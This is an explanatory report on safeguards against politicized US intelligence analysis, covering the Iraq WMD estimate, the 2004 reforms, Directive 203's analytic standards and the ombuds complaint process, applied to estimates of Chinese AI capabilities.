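# Safeguards against politicized intelligence on rival AI capabilities

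## What is an intelligence estimate, and how can politics distort it?

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment by analysts about something uncertain, such as how many missiles a rival will have in five years or whether a foreign government means to build a bomb. Leaders read estimates before they negotiate treaties, buy weapons or go to war. They also quote estimates in public to win support for decisions they have already made, which gives them a reason to want a particular answer. The United States has spent decades building rules to keep analysts' judgments honest, and analysts must now apply those rules to a new subject, the artificial intelligence of rival countries, above all China.

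A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Computing capacity is the amount of calculation that a company's or a country's chips can perform. Developers need a lot of it to train a frontier model and to run many copies, so it is a rough gauge of what a rival could build. An estimate of a rival's AI could carry unusual weight because a leader who believes that the rival is close to a decisive advantage may want to act before anyone can check the belief. The leader would also have little to rely on except the analysts' judgment, because the best evidence about an unreleased model would be on guarded computers, which satellites cannot inspect the way they once counted missile silos.

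### Who writes an estimate

The US intelligence community consists of eighteen agencies, from big ones such as the CIA and the FBI to the Coast Guard's intelligence office (Betts 2025). Nearly all belong to a department with its own policies to defend. The CIA does not, and in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, the political scientist Richard Betts argues that its analysts could therefore traditionally contradict those departments without harming their careers.

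The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), an office that Congress created in 2004, heads the US intelligence community. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton to the post in July 2026, according to *Estimating the estimators* by the intelligence historian Tom Griffin (2026). The National Intelligence Council (NIC) sits under the director, and its National Intelligence Officers are the government's most senior experts on their regions and subjects. They can task any agency for analytical help and have a say in what the agencies collect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*.

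The council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes how one is produced. The council first circulates terms of reference, which define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then work through it together, often slowly, before the agency heads and the DNI consider the result. The finished estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

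An agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the text or in a footnote, but the law requires the estimate to include alternative views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate." The main conclusions are the official position of the DNI, whom the President appoints.

John McLaughlin, who had been in charge of the process as deputy head of the CIA, told 9/11 Commission staff that all this negotiation watered down judgments. Senior intelligence officials who reviewed the work on Iraq in 2004 found that drafters mostly compiled earlier papers. They also found that estimates had seldom carried great weight in policy deliberations, although customers had often used them to promote their own agendas.

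A National Intelligence Estimate also covers only the foreign side, unlike a net assessment, which directly compares American and foreign strength. Leaving out the American side can matter. In late 1990, intelligence analysts predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and kill many people. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former staff member complained that the Senate Intelligence Committee had never received an assessment comparing American and Iraqi forces, or even heard that stealth aircraft would take part. Judging how far China is behind the United States in AI requires the same kind of comparison, so an estimate of Chinese AI in the customary form would provide only half of what is needed.

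### Raw reports and finished analysis

In *The CIA and American Foreign Policy*, Robert Gates, a longtime CIA officer who later ran the agency, listed its sources as satellites, the world's newspapers and broadcasts, diplomats, military attachés and secret agents. These sources provide raw reporting. As the former CIA analyst Julia Curlee (2026) explains in *What They Want to Hear*, a report from the field comes with a description of its source and warnings about how far to trust it, but nobody has yet weighed it against everything else the agencies know. Analysts do that weighing to produce finished analysis.

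Suppose an agent reports that a Chinese laboratory has trained a model far better than any it has released. To turn this raw report into finished analysis, someone has to ask how the agent could know, whether the laboratory had enough chips, and whether other sources support the claim. A politician who publishes the report without those answers can make a rumor look like a finding.

### How close should analysts sit to policymakers?

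The people who shaped this system disagreed early about where to put the analysts. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the research branch of American intelligence during World War II. After the war, the branch moved to the State Department, which scattered its researchers among the policy bureaus. Kent resigned in 1946 and in 1949 published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis.

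Jack Davis drew on long experience inside the CIA to reconstruct the argument in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (1992). Kent thought that good administration could cure most of the troubles that come with working directly for policymakers, such as trivial errands and slipping research standards. But he saw no way to stop analysts from skewing their findings to fit the wishes and fears of their bosses. He therefore wanted a separate organization that would "stand behind" policymakers "with the book open at the right page" and leave the choice of policy to others. He still urged analysts to seek constant guidance from policymakers, and conceded that too much distance was a greater danger than too little.

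Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run the CIA's Latin American branch, attacked the book in a review the same year. He thought Kent's analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read. Kendall wanted them to tell elected leaders which parts of a situation the United States could influence. He thought a useful estimate would identify what might bring General de Gaulle to power in France and how outside action could affect it, rather than predict that he would take power on a given day. Analysts cannot do that without also studying American policy options, and Kendall thought it absurd that their research had to exclude the United States.

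Davis doubts that Kent and Kendall ever had a real debate, and he thinks Kendall stood nearly alone in 1949. Much of Kendall's argument returned in the 1980s, when Gates ran the CIA's analysis. Gates complained that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and he wanted each paper to spell out what its judgments meant for US policy. Experienced analysts resisted, invoking Kent's name.

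Paul Pillar, a CIA veteran who had served as National Intelligence Officer for the Near East, describes the choice of how close intelligence agencies should be to policymakers as a trade-off between objectivity and relevance. In *The Perils of Politicization* (2010), he says that the debates have mostly ended in favor of closeness. The agencies therefore need some protection for their objectivity other than distance from policymakers.

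### The forms of politicization

Intelligence is politicized when leaders or analysts shape its judgments to suit a policy preference rather than the evidence. Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, reserves the term for attempts to manipulate the intelligence itself. If a leader quotes only the convenient parts of an honest estimate, he calls that neglect, but Pillar counts misleading public use as politicization too.

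In the crudest form of politicization, a superior demands a different answer. In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, wanted to show progress, and he reduced the estimates of enemy strength over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. Pillar recounts that the negotiators agreed to exclude certain militias from the count of enemy forces. This kept the total below the military command's ceiling, and only readers who reached the footnotes and back pages got the fuller picture. The Tet Offensive a few months later exposed how large the enemy's forces really were.

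Pillar thinks such direct pressure is uncommon, because analysts recognize it as improper and can refuse. Officials may have more influence by asking questions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration repeatedly asked the agencies to look for links between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaida. Analysts could answer every request carefully and honestly and still mislead by producing so many reports on one theory. A policymaker who sees all those reports may conclude that the theory has merit, forgetting that his own questions prompted them.

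Cherry-picking bypasses the analysts' work without changing it. In the same period, according to Curlee, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans pushed raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. Retaliation punishes analysts and frightens their colleagues. In 2025, for example, the DNI removed the acting head of the NIC after the council rejected a White House claim about a Venezuelan gang.

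Analysts can also distort their own work, and the best-documented American case again comes from the Vietnam War. Michael Warner's *Politicization and Advantage* (2019) describes how CIA economists insisted for years that Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. They kept this view despite growing signs that it was wrong, and changed it only in mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Sihanouk produced proof. A CIA historian who later interviewed participants found that some had been convinced the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse.

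Most distortion is probably smaller than any of this. Analysts usually judge matters of degree, such as how strong an army is or how fast it is growing, and Pillar likens such a judgment to a sliding lever that a slight influence can nudge. Weak evidence makes judgments easier to influence. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had to decide from unclear intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss." The Johnson administration wanted to declare that an attack had occurred. The analysts concluded that one had, but later research suggests they were wrong.

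The capability lag, a common measure of the AI race, can be adjusted in the same way. It is the time, usually in months, by which one country's best models trail another's. Analysts could shorten their estimate of it from nine months to four without writing anything they knew to be false.

Experts disagree about how often politicization happens. Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, an article on the official who hears analysts' complaints of bias, reports that surveys and evaluations show it to be rare. Pillar expects that awareness of leaders' preferences has some influence on most judgments. These views differ partly because much of the influence Pillar describes is unconscious, so analysts cannot report it in surveys.

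### Why leaders press on estimates they could ignore

Leaders are free to ignore an unwelcome estimate, so Rovner asks why one would risk a scandal by trying to change it. In his "oversell" model, a leader has committed himself to a controversial policy and needs to win support at home. Intelligence agencies control secrets that the public cannot check, which makes their endorsement uniquely persuasive and gives the leader strong reasons to press for it. Hedged findings are useless for winning an argument, so the pressure also produces false confidence, as Rovner said in an interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* (2014).

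He tested the model on three pairs of cases. The Johnson administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it. The Nixon and Ford administrations differed in many ways, but both politicized estimates of Soviet strategic power, Ford's through an outside panel called Team B. The last pair compares the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained the pattern better than personalities or the design of the agencies did. A handful of famous controversies cannot show how common the mechanism is, but the Johnson pair is good evidence that it exists, because the same administration changed its behavior. Pillar, too, dates Johnson's most serious politicization to when public support for the war was failing.

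If Rovner is right, pressure on an AI estimate should be greatest when a leader has to persuade the public or Congress to support an action such as seizing private laboratories or starting a war. A secret plan to sabotage a foreign project doesn't have to be justified publicly, so the more likely danger is that analysts will lean, without being told to, toward what they know their superiors already believe.

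### A charge that both sides make

Betts has called politicization "a fighting word" and observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of it when they disagree about conclusions. Under President Nixon, both sides had some grounds for complaint. In July 1970 he told his intelligence advisory board that the CIA might have slanted its reports on Sihanoukville on purpose, and that anyone who did so deserved to be fired. His own administration was meanwhile pressing analysts to harden their judgments of Soviet forces.

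Betts saw the same exchange of accusations in 2025, when the Trump administration accused its predecessors of corrupting an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Democrats in turn accused the administration of corrupting intelligence. He judged the administration's abuses far worse than any lapses by intelligence officers, but thought either side was unlikely to persuade the other with its reading of the evidence.

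Matthew Tompkins points out in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (2025) that no law or policy clearly separates serving a leader's priorities from giving in to his influence. An agency that writes more about Chinese AI because the President asks for it is doing its job. But if he asks only for signs of a Chinese breakthrough, the agency may be repeating the al-Qaida episode, and the two cases can look alike from outside.

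It is also hard to prove that politics changed an estimate. An investigator would have to know what the same analysts would have written under leaders who wanted something else, and Pillar concludes that very few cases can meet that test. Historians can say as much as they do about Sihanoukville because some analysts later explained what they had been trying to prevent.

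## What went wrong with the 2002 Iraq estimate, and what do the rules written afterwards require?

In an October 2002 estimate, the National Intelligence Council concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. Largely because of that failure, Congress and successive Directors of National Intelligence adopted new rules for analysts, which would govern an estimate of Chinese AI today.

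Two official inquiries explain how the analysts got Iraq so wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) checked the estimate against the reporting behind it. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the former judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* in March 2005 and could also use what postwar inspectors had found in Iraq.

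The agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. In September 2002, with Congress debating whether to authorize war, four senators asked for one. National Intelligence Council officers borrowed language from older papers, circulated a draft on September 23, and spent a day arguing over it with the agencies, whose heads approved it by October 1. An estimate usually takes three to six months. No outside experts reviewed this one, and the council's vice chairman later told Senate staff that such reviewers would only have formed "an amen chorus."

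Several analysts complained about the rush. They said that with more time they would have chosen their words more carefully, but many also said that their main conclusions would have been the same. Those conclusions included claims that Iraq had a chemical stockpile of up to 500 tons, had a bigger biological program than before the 1991 Gulf War, and would have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. The commission found that the agencies had been wrong about almost everything except Iraq's missiles.

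### The tubes and the invented source

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes. On April 10 its analysts judged that the tubes had little use except in centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that concentrate uranium for a bomb. The next day the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, replied that Iraq more likely wanted them for conventional weapons. The department was right. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

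The CIA's analysts stuck to their conclusion by asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, when they should have asked what the tubes suited best. They dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. They also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department, and one analyst told Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The contractors the CIA hired to examine the question saw only the CIA's material and finished in a day. The commission thought the analysts had built a theory that almost no evidence could disprove.

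The estimate's drafters attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies." But the four agencies that had weighed all the evidence on the tubes split evenly. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the theory, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau did not. The drafters got their majority by counting two more agencies, which collect intercepts and satellite images and do not do this kind of analysis.

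The main evidence on biological weapons came from a defector code-named Curveball, who described factories mounted on vehicles. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, and American agencies never had direct access to him. The Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which was responsible for his reports, translated them and passed them on without vetting him. CIA analysts trusted his account, which he had made up, because it matched what they already believed.

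Serious doubts about Curveball surfaced inside the agencies before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003. Nobody told Powell, who was trying to cut dubious material from his speech. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified another source as a fabricator but had never recalled his report, and his claims appeared in both the estimate and the speech.

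### The premise that nobody tested

The analysts started with a reasonable guess that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, and after the Gulf War the agencies had discovered that his nuclear program was far more advanced than they had thought. By 2002 the analysts were taking the guess for granted. Managers asked collectors to find out where Iraq kept its weapons, rather than whether it had any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant, and they took missing evidence as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things.

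The agencies already had ways to challenge a premise like this, such as using devil's advocates or organized groups called red teams to argue against the prevailing view. The Senate committee found that nobody had used these methods.

Analysts also based one judgment on another. They thought a certain kind of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Because of the trucks, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. Largely from those supposed shipments, they concluded that Iraq had resumed production and had a large stockpile, much of it new. Readers of the estimate saw the conclusion but could not tell how little evidence supported it. As an example with invented numbers, if each of the three steps had a 70 percent chance of being right when the one before it was right, the conclusion would have had about a 34 percent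 chance of being right.

### Dissents that shrank on the way to the public

The secret estimate did include disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a revived nuclear program. The Air Force, whose specialists knew the most about drones, wrote in a footnote that Iraq's new drone was probably for reconnaissance, not for delivering biological weapons.

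These doubts mostly disappeared from the white paper, an unclassified version that the agencies released the same month. The drafters kept the estimate of the chemical stockpile but cut the secret text's caveat that analysts had "little specific information" about it. They left out the Air Force's dissent and referred to the Energy Department's experts only as "some" specialists. They also removed "we judge" from claims about biological weapons, which made opinions read as facts, and added that Iraq might use such weapons against the American homeland.

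Council officials said they left out the agencies' names because revealing such splits in public might show Iraq which cover story Americans would believe. That would not justify the missing caveats, and the committee pointed out that a similar paper from 1998 had expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "Iraq probably." The committee concluded that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

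### The Office of Special Plans

Some claims about Iraq reached leaders without going through an estimate. The Office of Special Plans, the Pentagon unit that passed raw intelligence to senior officials, worked under Douglas Feith, the department's top policy official. People now use its name for several groups under Feith. One of them, the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, searched existing reports for ties between Iraq and al-Qaida. Feith's staff then told senior officials that those ties were closer than the intelligence agencies believed.

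The Senate committee left part of its inquiry into these groups for a second phase. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found their work on al-Qaida inappropriate, though neither illegal nor unauthorized. Feith's staff had produced what amounted to intelligence assessments without making clear how far these differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith's groups did not write the weapons estimate, so their work does not explain its mistakes about the tubes or Curveball. But it does show that a leader who dislikes the official analysis can get another one from people who are not bound by analysts' rules.

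### Did political pressure cause the mistakes?

The Senate committee found no evidence that officials tried to pressure analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons (conclusion reprinted by OnTheIssues). The commission agreed, and reported that analysts universally denied changing a judgment because of politics.

The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, as Media Matters (2006) noted in reply to a columnist who thought it had cleared President Bush. The Senate committee postponed that subject, and its members disagreed about whether analysts had been pressured. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, the senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, complained that the report failed to explain the "environment of intense pressure" around the analysts. The Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, saw no evidence of undue pressure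 on anyone. A Democratic aide told reporters that some analysts had felt a need to stress one piece of evidence over another, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Committee to release critical Iraq investigation*.

Paul Pillar, who was the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East at the time, objects that investigators mostly asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them. He argues that this would uncover only the crudest pressure, and that few analysts would admit to having given in. Pillar helped produce the white paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but the commission conceded part of his point. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes the commission acknowledging, right after its finding that politics had changed no judgments, that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged skepticism.

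The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a foreign policy institute, cited a chemical weapons analyst in Iraq who pressed the CIA to reconsider its claims and was then forced out of the agency's weapons center. The commission called such treatment bad management, while Carnegie thought managers were protecting a threat assessment that the White House relied on. The episode shows what could happen to an analyst who expressed doubts, but it cannot explain the estimate because it came after the invasion.

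The dates in the Senate report are better evidence, but they are mixed. The CIA made its mistake about the tubes in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the administration began its public campaign for war. Foreign intelligence services, which did not answer to Bush, also believed that Iraq had weapons. But the CIA's language grew stronger as the war approached. Its analysts wrote in January 2002 that Iraq's purchases were "consistent with" an attempt to restart uranium enrichment, in March that Iraq "may be trying" to do so, and in August that it "has begun." Joshua Rovner's oversell model, in which leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they need to win public support, predicts this kind of shift, but new reports were also arriving and may have caused some of it.

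The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that Carnegie researchers concluded in January 2004 that the shift suggested undue influence but did not prove it. That conclusion still seems right. The central errors probably began as honest ones, but the inquiries did not rule out that the political climate made analysts more confident in their mistaken judgments and less willing to re-examine them.

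### What Congress put into law

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, five months after the Senate report and three months before the commission's. The act is best known as a response to the September 11 attacks, but *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) quotes a Senate staff member who worked on it and traced its provisions on analysis to the errors over Iraq.

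Section 1017 addresses the failure to use red teams. It requires the DNI to set up a process, and put someone in charge of it, to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate." The law does not define when alternative analysis is appropriate, and it does not require a red team for any particular estimate, even one that might lead to war.

Section 1019 requires the DNI to assign a person or office to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and soundly argued. They must review finished work regularly and choose topics for review each year, but may not help write the products. The reviewers apply standards that the Iraq estimate would have failed on all counts. They check how well analysts described their sources, expressed uncertainty and separated evidence from assumptions, and whether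 they considered alternatives where appropriate.

Section 1020 requires the DNI to name an official to whom analysts can bring complaints of politicization or bias, now called the Analytic Ombuds.

Congress changed section 1019 in December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, an annotated copy of the law. The change added a yearly survey of intelligence employees about objectivity. It also dropped the requirement that the DNI brief Congress every year on the product reviews, so Congress is no longer guaranteed a regular account of the quality of the agencies' analysis.

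### Intelligence Community Directive 203

The act left the details to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Mike McConnell, then the DNI, issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* reported. James Clapper, a later DNI, replaced it with the Office of the DNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments made the ombuds more independent on paper and required yearly training for analysts.

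The directive sets five standards for analysis. Analysis must be objective, which requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to consider contrary information. It must be independent of political considerations, so a policy preference may not influence a judgment. It must be timely enough to act on. It must draw on all available sources, a principle the CIA had violated over Iraq when it kept information about Curveball's reliability from biological weapons analysts elsewhere. Finally, it must follow nine further rules, called the tradecraft standards.

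The directive does not mention Iraq, but most of the tradecraft standards correspond to something that went wrong there.

| Tradecraft standard | What analysts must do | Matching fault in the Iraq case |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe how good and credible the sources and methods are | Readers could not see how much depended on Curveball |
| Uncertainty | Give likelihood, confidence and the reasons for doubt | Drafters wrote that Iraq "has" weapons when analysts only believed it |
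| Assumptions | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and explain what changes if an assumption is wrong | Nobody stated the premise that Iraq was hiding weapons, or the chain of inference from the trucks |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation |
| Relevance | Address what readers need to know and what it implies | No close match |
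| Argument | Put the main message first, be consistent and acknowledge contrary evidence | The key judgments were firmer than the text behind them |
| Change | Explain departures from earlier judgments and tell readers of major disagreements between agencies | The head of the CIA did not hear of the dispute over the tubes for more than a year |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible, without avoiding hard ones | Most of the main conclusions were wrong |
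| Visuals | Use charts, maps and images where they help | No close match |

After a humiliating error, analysts may be tempted to make the opposite mistake and hedge so much that nobody can prove them wrong. The directive's standard on accuracy therefore also requires them to make any judgment that would be useful to their readers, even if it is difficult.

Each agency must grade its own products against the standards, and the DNI's office runs a separate review across all the agencies. The office reports that it evaluates hundreds of products and interviews hundreds of senior readers a year. Analysts can learn from these reviews, but because the reviews cover finished products, a president may already have acted on a bad assessment by the time a reviewer grades it.

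Curlee and Feinberg think the directive improved analysis only modestly. Its shared vocabulary made it easier to compare the work of different agencies. But they say its main ideas were already in Sherman Kent's 1949 book, and they doubt that the country needed two commissions and billions of dollars to relearn them.

### Likelihood and confidence

The directive divides likelihood into seven bands and gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms for them. It strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and a product that does mix them must include a note that the paired terms mean the same thing.

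| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

No band reaches 0 or 100 percent, so the scale has no word for certainty. Some bands are wide. "Unlikely" covers chances from one in five to almost one in two, and that difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to attack a data center.

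Likelihood is how probable an analyst judges an event to be, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quality of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. She might judge with low confidence that a Chinese laboratory will very likely finish a new model this year, if the evidence points that way but all comes from one unproven source.

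The directive does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because people easily confuse the two. The Iraq estimate blurred them. Under the heading "Moderate Confidence", it said that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. A reader could not tell whether "moderate" lowered the odds of a weapon or described the evidence. The estimate also expressed "high confidence" that analysts were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programs. This sounded like strong evidence of hidden weapons, but analysts could not tell whether Iraq was hiding anything or had ended the programs.

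### Rewriting a claim about Chinese AI

Suppose that an analyst writes, "China is about to reach superintelligence." The sentence breaks several of the rules at once. "About to" could mean next week or in three years. "Superintelligence" has no agreed test, and "China" could mean the government or any of several companies. The sentence gives no source and no probability, and a reader cannot tell how much of it is evidence and how much is guesswork. A version that followed the directive might look like this, with every fact and number invented for the example:

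> We judge it unlikely (20–45 percent) that by the end of 2027 any Chinese laboratory will have a model that outperforms leading human experts at almost all intellectual work. In March we judged this very unlikely (5–20 percent). We raised the estimate because of a new report about a large training run at one company. We have low confidence in this judgment. The report comes from a single agent, who heard about the run from a colleague and has not seen the results. He has been accurate about the company's hiring, but he wants a visa and may exaggerate. Satellite images show that the company has expanded its data center, but not what its computers are doing. We assume that the company has no more than 150,000 advanced chips. If it has secretly acquired twice as many, we would raise the likelihood to a roughly even chance. The company may instead have built a model that excels only at mathematics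 and programming, which would explain the agent's report equally well. Analysts at the Department of Energy favor this explanation and see almost no chance of the broader breakthrough by the end of 2027. We would raise our estimate if the company diverted chips from paying customers to research, or if a second source with direct access described the same results. We would lower it if the company's next public model showed little improvement, or if the agent's colleague turned out not to work on the project.

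The first paragraph gives a definition and a deadline, so that someone can later check whether the judgment was right. It also explains the change since March, so a reader comparing the two papers doesn't have to guess at it. A separate paragraph covers confidence and the source's weaknesses. The assumption about chips comes with a warning about what would follow if it were wrong. The Energy Department's dissent appears next to the main judgment and names the department.

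Signs that would lower the estimate matter as much as signs that would raise it. Analysts of Iraq treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, so hardly anything could have changed their minds. Analysts of secret AI projects can easily make the same error, because a laboratory that stops publishing may be hiding a breakthrough or may have nothing to publish.

Even the careful version could make an educated guess look like a measurement, because nobody has a long record of past superintelligence projects from which to calculate odds like "20–45 percent." The analysts also can't settle what to do, since two presidents could disagree about whether a one-in-three chance of a Chinese breakthrough is high enough to justify sabotage.

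### Whom the directive does not bind

The directive binds intelligence analysts and the heads of their agencies, but not the president, the vice president or the White House staff. A president could read the careful version of an estimate and then, without violating any of these rules, announce on television that China was about to reach superintelligence. Something similar happened with Iraq's aluminum tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, officials publicly cited the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges and played down the objections of the agencies that disputed it.

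Policy offices are also exempt unless someone formally designates them as part of the intelligence community. A new office like the Office of Special Plans could collect raw reports about Chinese laboratories, leave out any mention of weak sourcing, and present its own conclusions to the president.

The standards are flexible even for analysts, who under the directive adapt them to suit each product's purpose, sources and deadline. That makes sense for a two-paragraph warning about an attack in progress. But analysts would also get some leeway on a paper they have to write overnight because the president is considering a strike, and such a paper needs the rules more than most.

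A DNI can also rewrite the directive. The 2004 act would still require objective analysis and regular reviews, but the nine tradecraft standards, the seven bands and the rule about confidence are in the directive, not the act. Directives change with administrations. A list kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows that the DNI's office withdrew one in January 2025 and amended two others within the next two months. In 2022 Congress made yearly training on the standards mandatory in a law that names Directive 203, but the law also covers any "successor directive" and expires in December 2027.

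## What can an analyst do who believes an assessment is being bent?

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency drafts a paper on a Chinese AI laboratory and writes that she has low confidence in her sources. Her supervisor deletes the warning and changes "unlikely" to "likely", because he thinks the White House expects it. She can argue with him and ask him to print her dissent. If he refuses, she can make a complaint.

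### The complaint route

The ODNI's Directive 203 requires an analyst to start inside her own agency, whose head must name a person or office to answer analysts' concerns about the directive's standards. She can go to the ODNI's Analytic Ombuds once she has exhausted her agency's procedures, or earlier if she believes they would not keep her complaint confidential. She does not have to prove this. The exception is valuable because the person who hears her complaint inside the agency may work for the leaders she is complaining about.

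The ombuds can counsel the analyst, arbitrate between her and her supervisor, recommend a remedy, or open an inquiry into politicization, bias or poor tradecraft. An inquiry can cover more than one agency. But the directive sets no deadline for an inquiry and gives the ombuds no power to change, delay or withdraw a paper. The paper could therefore reach the president the next morning with the disputed "likely" unchanged, even if the ombuds agreed with the analyst on every point.

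The ombuds must keep complaints confidential so that analysts can speak without fear of reprisal. Analysts have good reason to want that protection after the 2025 removal of the NIC's acting head. But confidentiality does not cover "significant misconduct", violations of law or ethics, or cases where the law rules out confidentiality. The directive does not define significant misconduct, so an analyst whose boss ordered her to invent evidence could not be sure that the ombuds would keep her complaint private. Her supervisor may also guess who complained if only three people in her agency write about a particular laboratory.

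The ombuds is the DNI's principal adviser on objectivity but reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration. According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, this deputy also leads the NIC and the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary written for the president. Under this arrangement, which Curlee calls "a complaint box held by the perpetrator," the ombuds may have to investigate papers that his or her boss is responsible for.

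The directive says the ombuds operates independently, and it now bars the ombuds from holding any other ODNI job. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The Trump administration's bias is polluting the integrity of the intelligence community* describes the older arrangement, in which the ombuds was also chief of the ODNI's group for analytic standards. The directive does not protect the ombuds from dismissal.

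### Where the job came from

The CIA created the first such post in the early 1990s under its director, Robert Gates. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former analysts had accused him of slanting intelligence on the Soviet Union while he was a senior manager, which he denied. The new ombudsman gave analysts somewhere to take such charges. The 2004 intelligence reform act extended the idea to all the agencies. The ODNI's first ombudsman was Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a Georgetown University historian who specialized in China, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

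The CIA still has its own ombudsman, whose duties Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*. The CIA director chooses the ombudsman from the agency's current or former senior officers. The ombudsman must look into complaints of politicization, decide whether it happened and recommend a remedy. He or she must also survey the staff every year, and report to both congressional intelligence committees on the survey and the complaints.

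The law also requires the CIA's ombudsman to monitor subjects with a high risk of politicization and to ensure that any change in the agency's conclusions comes from proper analysis. An ombudsman who counted Chinese AI among those subjects could ask about a sudden drop in the estimated capability lag, even if no analyst dared to complain. Directive 203 does not require the ODNI's ombuds to monitor subjects this way or to report to Congress.

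### The inquiry into the 2020 election

The fullest public account of an ombudsman's inquiry is an ODNI (2021) report by Barry Zulauf, then its ombudsman. It covers the agencies' analysis of Russian and Chinese efforts to influence the 2020 presidential election. Ombudsmen at three agencies had brought him complaints, and he had already begun a review when the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on October 29, 2020. He sent them his findings on January 6, 2021.

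Zulauf held listening sessions with analysts and managers from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the NIC and other offices. He interviewed senior leaders in confidence and gathered emails. Some people would share documents or comments only if he kept their names out of the report.

Zulauf also asked the ODNI's reviewers to grade the election papers published between January and October 2020 as they would any others. They found no sign of politicization, but Zulauf did when he asked how officials had edited and cleared the papers. The regular product reviews under the 2004 act can miss political interference because reviewers see only the finished text, not the earlier drafts or the arguments over them.

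#### How leaders changed the judgments on Russia

Zulauf's worst example was a set of talking points from March 2020. Bill Evanina, the government's senior counterintelligence official, delivered them but had not written them. He assumed they gave the agencies' agreed view because ODNI and NIC officials had told him so. But analysts had objected to them, and the drafters had not fully addressed the objections. Zulauf could not find anyone who admitted to writing them.

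In May the NIC published a memo on threats to the election. Analysts from many agencies had agreed on the early drafts, but the council's chair rewrote the text so that it opened with what the agencies did not know. Analysts complained that this buried the main warning, while the chair told Zulauf it was good tradecraft. The acting DNI, Richard Grenell, then held the memo up for weeks, and it went through, in Zulauf's words, "what appears to be politically motivated editing." Nobody fully cleared the changes with the agencies. The published memo differed sharply from what the agencies were reporting elsewhere.

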